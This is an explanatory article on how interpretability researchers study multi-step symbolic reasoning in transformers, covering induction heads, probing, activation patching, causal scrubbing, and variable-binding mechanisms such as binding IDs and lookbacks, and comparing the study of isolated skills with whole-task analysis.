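# Interpreting how neural networks perform multi-step symbolic reasoning: isolated skills versus whole-task analysis

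## Multi-step symbolic reasoning and the tools for looking inside a network

Symbolic reasoning means working with symbols according to how they relate to one another, whichever symbols they are. For example, if x equals y and y equals 7, then x equals 7, and the same step works with other letters and numbers. The reasoning is multi-step when the result of one operation feeds the next, as in algebra, formal logic, computer programs and route-finding. Neural networks now do a good deal of this reasoning, although nobody wrote the rules into them. Training produces whatever procedure they use by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights.

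Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover those procedures. They record a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and try to describe the computation step by step. Such a description is called a mechanism. They can study a single operation, such as looking up the value of a variable, or a whole task that requires several operations to work together. They don't yet know how far explanations of single operations combine to explain a whole task.

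A very small program is enough to show what needs explaining:

`K = apple, B = K, D = B, print D`

The right continuation is "apple", and finding it takes three lookups, from D to B, from B to K, and from K to "apple". The procedure doesn't depend on the word's meaning or the choice of letters, so it would still work if "piano" replaced "apple" or the letters were consistently renamed. The underlying operation is variable binding, which associates a symbol with a value so that the value can later be found through the symbol.

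A language model can get to "apple" in two ways. It can write out the steps ("D is B, B is K, K is apple"), which is called chain of thought. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so no single stage of the computation has to do more than one lookup. It can also answer at once, in which case it has to do all three lookups within one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output that produces one token of text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses a path-finding task because it requires the network to take several reasoning steps before each token, without writing them down. Studying these unwritten steps requires special tools.

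### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program above has fourteen if every letter, word, comma and equals sign counts as one. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and from then on keeps one vector per token position. That vector is the residual stream. The network's layers change it in turn, and each layer contains two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward layer (often "MLP"), which transforms the information at each position separately. At any one position the update in layer l is

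x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where x(l−1) is the residual stream as the layer finds it, a(l) is the combined output of the attention heads and m(l) the output of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer the network multiplies the final position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

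Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so at every point the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have contributed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where information written by one layer stays until another layer removes it. Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so the stream can carry many messages without them interfering with each other.

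An attention head does two separable things. It determines where position i reads from by computing a query vector at i and a key vector at every position j up to and including i, taking the dot product of the query with each key, and converting the results into weights A(i,j) that sum to one. It determines what gets moved by multiplying each source vector by a separate matrix, then adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at i. In the language models discussed here, no position can attend to a later one, so information flows only from left to right.

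A lookup that needs the result of an earlier lookup has to happen in a later layer, because heads in the same layer all work from the same input. The network's depth therefore limits how many sequential lookups it can make in a single forward pass, though it can make more across several passes by writing out its steps.

### Induction heads, the simplest known copying mechanism

If a text contains the tokens A B and later reaches A again, B is a sensible guess for the next token. Transformers learn to make this guess with a pair of attention heads in successive layers.

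The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity to the current position. The residual stream at B then encodes both the current token, B, and the token before it, A. The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second A, it computes a query that amounts to "preceded by A". The key at B now matches this query, so the head attends to B, copies B's identity to the current position and raises B's logit. One layer could not do this, because nothing at B's position records the preceding token until the previous-token head has run. Elhage and colleagues accordingly found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

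Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, statistics about which words usually go together can't help. The same rule applies whichever tokens appear, and in that limited sense it is a symbolic operation.

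A literal induction head would not solve the example program, though. After the second K, it predicts "=", because "=" followed the first K. Fetching "apple" requires a pair of heads with a longer reach, or some other arrangement, plus a way to chain one fetch to the next. Induction heads are probably the best understood of the mechanisms closely related to variable lookup.

Researchers understand induction heads better in small models than in large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and deleted attention heads in more than 50,000 trials. They rate their evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the text gets longer) as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large models.

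### Reading activations: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A researcher can write many programs of the same shape as the example, with different words in place of "apple", and run each through the network, recording the residual stream at the K in "B = K" after, say, the fourth layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to name the word from these recordings. If it succeeds on new programs, the value of K is present at that position. This is informative because the token there is only the letter K, and its initial vector contains no information about the word, so the network must have moved the value there.

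Brinkmann and colleagues study a network that receives a tree as a list of edges, each a pair of nodes. They use a linear probe at the position of an edge's end node to recover the whole edge. The probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, is 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. This increase shows that the information reaches that position in the first layer, and the low initial score shows that the probe would not have succeeded on just any input.

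That worry is often justified, because a flexible enough classifier can memorise its training data or work out the property by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a standard check called the control task, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtract the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity, which tends to be higher for linear probes than for non-linear ones.

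No control of this kind addresses the deeper limitation that probing doesn't test whether the network uses the information the probe finds. The researcher trains the probe on activations the network has already produced, so the probe has no effect on the network's computation. Belinkov discusses experiments in which a property took the same value in every training example, giving the models no reason to track it. Probes recovered the property anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and credit it with a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They add that high probe accuracy still does not establish that a model depends on the information.

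The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's unembedding matrix, normally used after the last layer, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. Suppose that at the final D of the example the top-scoring token were "B" after layer 3, "K" after layer 5 and "apple" after layer 7. It would look very much as if the network were following the chain backwards, one letter at a time. The method makes sense because the residual stream is a running sum, so whatever a layer adds in the direction of "apple" stays in the total unless a later layer removes it.

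A blank reading from the lens means much less than a clear one, because the lens can only pick up information in the form in which the network would output it. Elhage and colleagues observed that in large models the unembedding interacts with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so an intermediate result can be stored in the others. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews literature in which probes find a great deal that next-token predictions do not reveal, including the grammatical structure of sentences. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer to get around this limitation, but it takes on some of a probe's problems. Even a clear reading is only an observation, since "K" might appear at layer 5 as a by-product that no later layer uses.

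Pictures of attention weights have a related weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that these pictures show where information may be flowing from, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

### Intervening: ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a network uses a component by changing that component and observing the effect on the network's output. The crudest method is ablation, which removes the component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

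If ablating a component makes the answer wrong, the component mattered, but it may have had no part in the lookups. For example, deleting a head that only detects that the text is code could make the network fail on the example program. Zero and mean ablation also put the network in a state that may never occur in normal operation, and its erratic behaviour there can make a component look more or less important than it is. Ablation can also understate a component's importance because, in some models, "backup" heads take over when a researcher disables the usual one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was.

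Activation patching is more precise. It needs two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version that needs three runs of the network. For the example program, they look like this.

1. The clean run. Feed in "K = apple, B = K, D = B, print D" and save all the activations. The network answers "apple".
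2. The corrupted run. Feed in the same program with "pear" in place of "apple". The network answers "pear".
3. The patched run. Feed in the "pear" program again, but at one chosen place, say the residual stream at the K in "B = K" after layer 4, overwrite the activation with the saved one from the clean run. Let the rest of the computation proceed and look at the answer.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit(apple) − logit(pear), rescaled so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer:

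effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

As a made-up example, if LD is +6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, a patch that brings it to +3 has an effect of (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75. The researcher repeats the patched run for every position and layer and maps the effects.

Two corners of the map equal exactly 1 for any network. Patching the word itself before the first layer restores the clean input, and patching the final position after the last layer inserts the clean answer. Between these corners, different mechanisms would produce different patterns. The network might pass the value along the chain, from "apple" to the K in "B = K", then to the B in "D = B", and from there to the final position. Or the final position might trace the letters back to the right place and then retrieve the value directly.

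| Place of the patch | Effect if the value travels along the chain | Effect if the final position follows the letters back |
|---|---|---|
| "apple", before the first layer | 1 | 1 |
| K in "B = K", middle layers | high, until the next position has copied the value | about 0 |
| B in "D = B", somewhat later layers | high, until the final position has copied the value | about 0 |
| final D, after the last layer | 1 | 1 |

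*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) applies this experimental design to longer programs with digits as values.

The same map also shows how selective patching is. The "apple" and "pear" programs contain identical letters, so any head that works only on the letters has the same activations in both runs, and patching it changes nothing even if the network depends on it. In a network that follows the letters back, patching would therefore miss the most interesting heads. To find them, a researcher could add a line "M = pear" to the program and corrupt it by changing "B = K" to "B = M", which redirects the pointer but leaves both fruits in place. Heimersheim and Nanda state the general rule that a positive result locates only activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts.

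The choice of corruption also affects which layers appear important. Some researchers add random noise to the key word's vector instead of swapping in a comparable word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, while the swap produced hardly any. The peak under noise was two to five times as high, regardless of how many neighbouring layers they patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the effects were instead more concentrated under the swap. They suspect that noise puts the network's internals into an unfamiliar state, and they recommend swapping.

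The logit difference can also mislead. In the invented example, suppose a patch carries no information about "apple" and only damages the network, so that it gives the two fruits equal logits. LD rises from −6 to 0, and the formula gives an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, which respond very unevenly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

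"Interchange intervention" is another name for the same operation, which researchers often apply to only part of a vector. Let x be the residual stream in the current run, x′ the residual stream from the other input, and P the projection onto a chosen subspace. The patched vector is x − Px + Px′, which swaps the contents of the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers can use this to test, for instance, whether a network stores the values of variables separately from their names. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions for values and 26 for names, and swapping them had the intended effect in 92.17% and 87.08% of cases, respectively.

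Swapping activations along a subspace can change a network's answer without revealing how the network normally computes it. The subspace may combine one direction that carries the information but has no effect on later components with another that can change the output but is normally inactive. The swap then uses the information in the first direction to activate the second, which changes the answer by a route the network doesn't use on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an "interpretability illusion". Researchers should take this risk more seriously the more freely they search for a subspace that works.

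### Testing a whole hypothesis: causal scrubbing

Patching shows where in a network an activation matters, but it does not by itself test a claim about what that activation represents. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a stricter procedure for testing such claims. The researcher writes down a complete hypothesis about which components matter and what each one represents. The procedure then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, all in the same run.

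Say the hypothesis is that the residual stream at the K in "B = K" represents the value of K, and that nothing else about it matters. Then it should be safe to replace that activation with one from any other program in which K is also "apple", however different the remaining lines. Components outside the hypothesis get activations from random programs. If the network keeps answering well, the hypothesis has survived a hard test. Brinkmann and colleagues express the outcome as a share of recovered performance:

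L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Each L is a loss, which measures prediction error. L_model is the loss of the original network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss of a network that gives all tokens the same logit. The result is 1 if the replacements leave the loss unchanged and 0 if they raise it to L_random.

Redwood Research applied the method to induction heads, the best-known mechanism in the field, in a two-layer model on ordinary web text. In the textbook account, the induction head's keys come from the previous-token head, and its queries and values come directly from the token vectors. This account recovered only 35% of the performance. An expanded account, which let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some other pathways, recovered 86%.

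The percentage is hard to interpret, and one of the method's authors wrote some months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." It depends partly on the choice of baseline loss. If L_model = 0.1 and L_scrubbed = 0.5, the recovered share is 82% against a baseline of 2.3, the loss from guessing among ten equally likely words. For the same hypothesis and network, it is 91% against a baseline of 4.6. Baselines do vary between studies. In another experiment, Redwood Research set the baseline using randomly permuted labels instead of uniform logits.

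Causal scrubbing also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If the value of K were the first word of every program in the test set, the hypotheses "this activation holds the value of K" and "this activation holds the first word" would allow the same replacements and get the same score, even though the first describes variable binding and the second a shortcut. Telling them apart requires programs in which the value of K is not the first word.

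### Present, used, sufficient

Three claims about information inside a network are easy to confuse: that it is present, that the network uses it, and that it is sufficient for the behaviour. For example, a probe at the comma after "B = K" might well decode "apple". If it does, but patching the activations at that comma never changes the answer, then the value is present there but the network does not use it in this task.

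Use can mean necessity or sufficiency, and the direction of the patch determines which one an experiment tests. The three runs above insert clean activations into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run and shows which activations are necessary for the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score other models' outputs, uses these terms to label its patching modes.

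Neither result implies the other. Imagine a network with two routes to "apple", one that follows the chain and one that just copies the first word after an equals sign. Noising either route alone leaves the answer intact because the other still produces it, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that neither matters. Denoising either one restores the answer. Now imagine that the corrupted program differs in both the fruit and the pointers, and that the answer depends on getting both right. Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first arrangement OR and the second AND, and note that both can occur in real transformers, OR as redundant heads and AND as heads that depend on earlier ones.

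Sufficiency tests can also overstate the importance of a single component. Restoring the clean activations at the final position after the last layer fully recovers the answer, because the rest of the network has already computed it by then. A more demanding test applies to a circuit, which is a subset of components and the connections between them. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logic puzzles in pretrained language models, replaces everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from a different prompt and checks whether the answer holds. A circuit that passes is not necessarily the smallest that would, and researchers disagree about whether it is the only correct explanation. The result also applies only to the prompts tested, so a circuit that suffices for programs with three assignments may not help explain programs with ten.

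## What counts as a skill and what counts as a whole task

A skill is a single reusable operation that a reasoning task requires, such as copying, looking up a variable or applying one rule. To study a skill in isolation, a researcher builds inputs on which that operation alone determines the answer, then looks for the mechanism that performs it. A whole task is a problem that requires several skills, or repeated uses of one, which the network itself must select and order. A researcher studying a whole task has to find out which skills the network uses as well as how each one works.

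*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides earlier research in much the same way, into studies of individual components and studies of how components organise into network-wide strategies. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), most mechanistic studies of mathematical reasoning cover a single step of calculation, and multi-step reasoning that a model does without writing out the steps remains poorly understood.

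### Tasks as graphs of skills

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give these ideas a formal version. They represent a task as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from node u to node v means that v needs u's output. Every skill k is a function f_k from inputs to outputs. If κ(v) is the skill used at node v, then

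x_v = ψ_v(ℓ_v, outputs of all nodes with an arrow into v)

z_v = f_κ(v)(x_v)

Here ℓ_v is the information the problem supplies at that node, and ψ_v combines ℓ_v with the earlier results to form the node's input x_v. The node's output is z_v. A final node, the sink, outputs the answer.

In the program `K = apple, B = K, D = B, print D`, the three lookups are the nodes, and each lookup after the first needs the result of the one before it.

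This is a single-skill chain, the simplest of three shapes that He and colleagues distinguish. In a multi-skill chain, the nodes still form a line but the skill changes, so the solver has to turn one skill's output into suitable input for another. In a branch-merge graph, one result can feed several later nodes, and one node can need several earlier results. The solver can work through the branches in different orders but has to keep each branch's result until the branches merge.

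The graph describes the problem, but a network may solve it another way. Even the short program could be solved either by passing the value forward along the chain or by copying the first word after an equals sign. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) separates the problem's structure from the network's method in an artificial task. Each input is a random string of bits. Simple functions, each using a few of the bits, feed a tree of NAND operations, and the network never receives the tree or any intermediate result. Regrouping NAND operations generally changes the answer, so the tree does not collapse into one flat formula. The task therefore has a definite structure "without forcing the learner's execution graph".

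### A matter of degree

Looking up K in "K = apple" is clearly a skill, and evaluating a program with arithmetic is clearly a whole task. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, use problems like this one:

`A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ?`

The solver has to put A and B aside, work out that C is 3, then that B is 5, and finally that A is 6. This requires addition, variable lookup and a way to find the right order, which here is the reverse of the reading order.

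A chain of four assignments falls somewhere between a skill and a whole task. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on programs with chains of one to four assignments. Every step uses the same skill, looking up a variable, but the network also has to do things that a single lookup doesn't involve. It has to repeat the lookup the right number of times, stop when it reaches a number and ignore distractors, which are assignments that don't lead to the answer. The path-finding task of Brinkmann and colleagues is also borderline. It repeats one operation, climbing a level of a tree, but their network also worked on several stretches of the path in parallel and had a heuristic to fall back on.

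Difficulty can also vary within one kind of program. Kudo and colleagues grade their programs by the number of calculations, variables whose values can't be computed right away, and distractors. Each equation has at most one variable on the right, so the calculations that lead to the answer always form a chain. A line such as A = B + C would require merging two values.

The boundary also depends on how finely a researcher divides the work, so a claim that a network has "a skill" is always relative to some list of skills. He et al. count inserting a number into a binary search tree as one skill. But the tree keeps smaller values to the left and larger ones to the right, so insertion means comparing the new number with one node after another on the way down. Most accounts also treat an induction head's copying as one operation, although it takes two attention heads with different functions.

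### Training on parts and training on wholes

If a whole task were only the sum of its skills, a model that had mastered each skill separately should be able to solve the task. Researchers can test this from the model's behaviour alone.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, with a "skill tree" that arranged ten kinds of arithmetic problem from simple operations up to combinations of them. They trained T5, a family of pretrained language models, on the simple kinds and tested it on the combinations. In one test, the training problems looked like "A=1+2, A=?" and "A=1, B=2, B=?", and the test problems looked like "A=1+2, B=2+3, B=?". The models scored at least 99.5% on the training kinds but 35% to 52% on the combination, depending on model size.

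Unfamiliar variable names hardly reduced accuracy. The models scored 100% in two of the three tests with longer problems. In the third, where the longer problems also required more references to variables, they scored 57% to 62%. Across all the tests, accuracy fell most consistently when the test problems required more of these references than the training problems did.

Those figures are out of date. When Kudo and colleagues returned to similar programs in 2024, newer language models solved them almost perfectly after seeing three worked examples and writing out their steps. The programs used smaller numbers and the test was easier in other ways, but the earlier failures clearly did not reflect a fixed limit of neural networks.

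He and colleagues tested the idea again with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for correct final answers. They used five common data structures: arrays, binary search trees, Bloom filters, hashmaps and heaps. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, trained on "atomic" tasks with a single operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Another copy trained on "compound" tasks, which required it to carry out a sequence of operations and give the final state. Both copies trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10, and were tested on problems of length up to 30.

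Compound training helped with both kinds of task. Atomic training helped with single operations but carried over poorly to sequences:

| Shape of the task | What the model had to do | Effect of atomic training on the compound task |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Repeated insertions | Marginal gain |
| Multi-skill chain | Insertions mixed with deletions | Little or no gain |
| Branch-merge graph | Building a segment tree | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero as length grew |

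A segment tree stores summaries of a list. To build one, the model repeatedly splits the list into halves, summarises the pieces and merges the summaries. For example, the sums of [2, 5] and [1, 4] are 7 and 5, which merge into 12. The atomic-trained model failed at the whole task even though it, like every other version, was close to perfect on the separate operations. The compound-trained model did far better, but its performance also fell sharply with length. On the multi-skill chains, two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same asymmetry.

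For the same number of training steps, compound problems gave more practice than atomic ones, because a compound problem contained five to ten operations and an atomic problem only one. This may account for part of the gap on the chains. It is a weaker explanation for segment trees, where performance on the separate operations was already so high that more practice could barely have improved it.

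Compound training transferred only modestly to tasks that needed a new skill, such as dividing points in a plane along one coordinate. The asymmetry did appear outside data structures, in a small experiment on calling software functions, where atomic examples needed one function call and compound examples needed several.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the probability of a wrong final answer after T steps:

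P(wrong answer) ≤ C_T × ε

The error rate on atomic problems is ε. The coverage factor C_T compares how often each pairing of a skill with a particular input comes up during a compound task with how often it comes up in atomic training. It takes the worst case over all pairings:

C_T = max over c of [μ_1(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c)

Here q(c) is the frequency of pairing c in atomic training, and μ_t(c) is its probability at step t if the model has made no mistake so far. C_T is at least T, and equals T only if the two sets of frequencies match exactly. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the lowest possible bound on the failure rate is 20%. If one pairing is five times as common in the compound task as in atomic training, the bound rises to at least 100% and is uninformative.

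Suppose a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list in order, and it always fails on the last insertion but makes no other mistakes. In this worst case, it gets 95% of the single insertions right and every complete sequence wrong.

The bound may not apply to branching tasks, because several operations can be ready at the same time and no atomic exercise includes choosing between them. It is easier to infer the error rate on a step from the error rate on the whole task. If a mistake at the first step always makes the final answer wrong, the error rate on that step cannot exceed the error rate on the whole task.

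Practising the parts can still help. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to report whether certain bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Each atomic task covered its own group of four bits, and the composite task covered all sixteen bits from four groups. When the training data included the atomic tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, compared with none of 40 trained on the same total number of examples from the composite task alone. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks compute the answer for each group in one layer and combine the answers in the next. They describe the task as "fairly contrived".

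Two skills can be entirely separate in a task's definition and still share neurons in the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one of the two recoverable. Often, some ability at the other task also came back with a little retraining. The amount of overlap varied a good deal with the random starting weights.

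### Trained from scratch or pretrained

The second choice, which is independent of the first, is whether to train a network from scratch on the problem or study how a language model already trained on general text solves it. Together, the two choices give four combinations.

Wu and colleagues and *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) both used networks trained from scratch. In the algebra task, the network completes equations between symbols whose meanings change from one sequence to the next. For a single skill in pretrained models, Wu and colleagues cite Feng and Steinhardt's work on "binding ID vectors", which associate an entity with its attribute. The logic problems in *A Implies B* are an example of a whole task in pretrained models.

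| | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Wu and colleagues: following variable assignments | Feng and Steinhardt: linking an entity to its attribute |
| Whole task | Todd and colleagues: algebra with unknown symbols | *A Implies B*: combining logical rules and facts |

Training from scratch lets researchers control everything the network learns. Todd and colleagues could ensure that no symbol had a fixed meaning, whereas a pretrained model's vector for "108" may already encode that the number is even. Researchers can also save copies of the network during training and watch a mechanism develop. But the mechanism may exist only in that small network. *A Implies B* found that three-layer transformers trained on the logic problem were almost always right but mixed together steps that the pretrained models kept separate.

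### The case for isolation and the case for whole tasks

The argument for isolating skills has three premises.

1. To find out what a component does, a researcher has to change one feature of the input, keep the rest fixed and know how the answer should change.
2. In a problem built around one skill, this is possible, because the researcher generates every input and knows a correct algorithm.
3. Skills are reusable, so the mechanisms found this way also operate in larger tasks.

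If all three hold, isolated skills are the right place to start, and explanations of larger tasks can build on them.

Wu and colleagues' patching experiments satisfy the first two premises, because they change only the number at the end of the relevant chain and the correct answer changes with it. Kudo and colleagues' later programs allow similar control over probes. All problems at one level have the same format, and the training and test data share no arithmetic expressions, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising sums.

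The third premise is much less secure. The bound derived by He and colleagues relies on a version of it, that a model is as reliable at an operation inside a longer problem as it is at that operation alone. They acknowledge that this makes the bound optimistic. Interpretability requires the stronger assumption that the network uses the same mechanism in both settings, since it could be equally accurate in both while using different mechanisms.

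Researchers who favour whole tasks start from different premises.

1. Several algorithms can often produce the same answer to the same problem.
2. A problem built around one skill largely settles in advance which skill the network will use.
3. Behaviour on a multi-step problem depends on which skills the network uses and how they interact.

Studying skills in isolation therefore leaves out part of what needs explaining. In one of Todd and colleagues' sequences, the network must complete "dp =" after the equations "dc = c" and "dp = p". It could copy the earlier answer, or it could infer that d leaves other symbols unchanged, as multiplying by 1 does. Both methods give p, so the researchers had to build special sequences to tell them apart. They also found that in some problems the attention head responsible for copying instead suppressed a wrong answer, which a study of copying alone would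 probably have missed.

When a network can solve a task using different skills, researchers do not know in advance which algorithm to look for, and their list of candidates may be incomplete.

### Choosing a problem to analyse

*A Implies B* proposes a compromise between isolated skills and whole tasks. The circuit for a very simple problem, such as copying part of the input, will reveal little about reasoning, while an ordinary maths word problem is too complex for researchers to change systematically, and they will struggle to separate the components involved. The problem should also be natural, meaning that it often occurs as part of harder reasoning problems.

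The study's own choice has two rules and three facts:

`A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?`

The model has to find the rule about C, then the fact that determines the answer. Changing the C in the question to E means the model needs a different rule and fact, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Existing reasoning benchmarks rarely allow such controlled changes, because their questions vary too much in wording and content. The two smaller models were less accurate with "and" than with "or", so the researchers analysed only the "or" version for those models.

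Google DeepMind's interpretability team apply a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written after they gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They want each project to have a proxy task, an objective test where success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. The test can be as simple as a falsifiable prediction from the proposed explanation. They hold work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because such models may have quirks that do not generalise. Studying the networks of Wu and colleagues and of Todd and colleagues therefore needs a stronger justification than studying pretrained models. This objection matters most when a study claims to show how large language models reason. It matters much less for a claim about what is possible, because one small network that learns variable binding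 is enough to show that transformers can learn it without a built-in memory for variables.

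## A skill studied alone: following chains of variable assignments

Following a chain of assignments such as `K = apple, B = K, D = B, print D` requires repeating one skill, looking up a variable's value. This skill depends on variable binding, which an ordinary computer provides through addressable memory. The variable's name leads to a location that holds its value, and the computer uses the same mechanism to fetch any value.

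Neural networks have no such memory built in, and cognitive scientists disputed for decades whether they could learn to manage without it. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics, set three requirements, which *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) describes. An operation on a variable must be definable without reference to the variable's current value, it must do the same thing to every value, and the link between variable and value must be recoverable afterwards. A system that learned to inflect verbs this way would also inflect invented verbs it had never seen. Marcus argued that the standard multilayer networks of the time generally could not do this. Wu and colleagues recount that some critics conceded that a network might behave systematically, but thought it would then merely be implementing a classical symbol-processing architecture.

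Other researchers worked out how to write bindings into vectors by hand. *Attention as Binding* (2025) gives the general form, which for the example program begins

e = var_K ⊗ val_K + var_B ⊗ val_B + …

Here ⊗ is the outer product, the grid of all products between the entries of two vectors. If the variables' vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying e by var_K returns val_K exactly, because every other term becomes zero. So a network can hold bindings in principle, but finding out whether training would ever produce such a scheme meant looking inside trained networks.

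### Binding IDs and lookbacks in pretrained models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short passages that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model attaches the same abstract label, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Alice and France get ID 0, Bob and Thailand get ID 1, and the model answers by finding the country that has Bob's ID. They also propose that the label is a vector, which the model simply adds to the word's own representation:

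activation at "France" = f(France) + b(0)

activation at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(1)

This implies that adding the difference b(1) − b(0) at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference by averaging over many passages. In LLaMA-30B, the intervention cut accuracy on the original question from at least 99% to at most 3%. Doing the same to the people's names, which carry their own label vector, had the same effect. When they did both at once, the changes cancelled and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

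The labels also partly carry over between tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, where chance is 33%, the model scored 88% using label vectors estimated from the same task, 71% using vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% using vectors from a task with biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the attribute directly to the entity, without such labels. They describe their work as part of an effort to decompose reasoning into "primitive skills", which is the approach of studying skills in isolation.

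*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how Llama-3-70B uses labels to retrieve information, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In the mechanism, which the paper calls a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information, such as "second drink", to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token that will need the payload. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. An induction head is simpler because it copies the reference information only to the payload's location.

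One experiment uses two stories. In the first, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, after "beer". In the other, the correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. Patching the final token's activation from the second story into the first changes the answer to "tea" if the patch comes after layer 56. Between layers 34 and 52, the same patch changes the answer to "beer", the first drink in the story being patched. In those layers, the final token's activation must encode something like "the first drink" and not yet the drink itself.

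Both studies used very few pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups of items and found that order of mention still determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. The models also searched by the queried word itself and used a pointer straight to the answer word. A simulation that combined all three methods agreed 95% with the model's output probabilities. The mechanism found in the smallest setting was therefore incomplete even for a single lookup, and studies of other isolated skills may have the same problem.

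Models must also handle bindings that change. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, told models that box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, swapped the contents, and asked about R. The models seem to keep the original bindings after the swap and, when asked about R, search for S's label instead. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for the model to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

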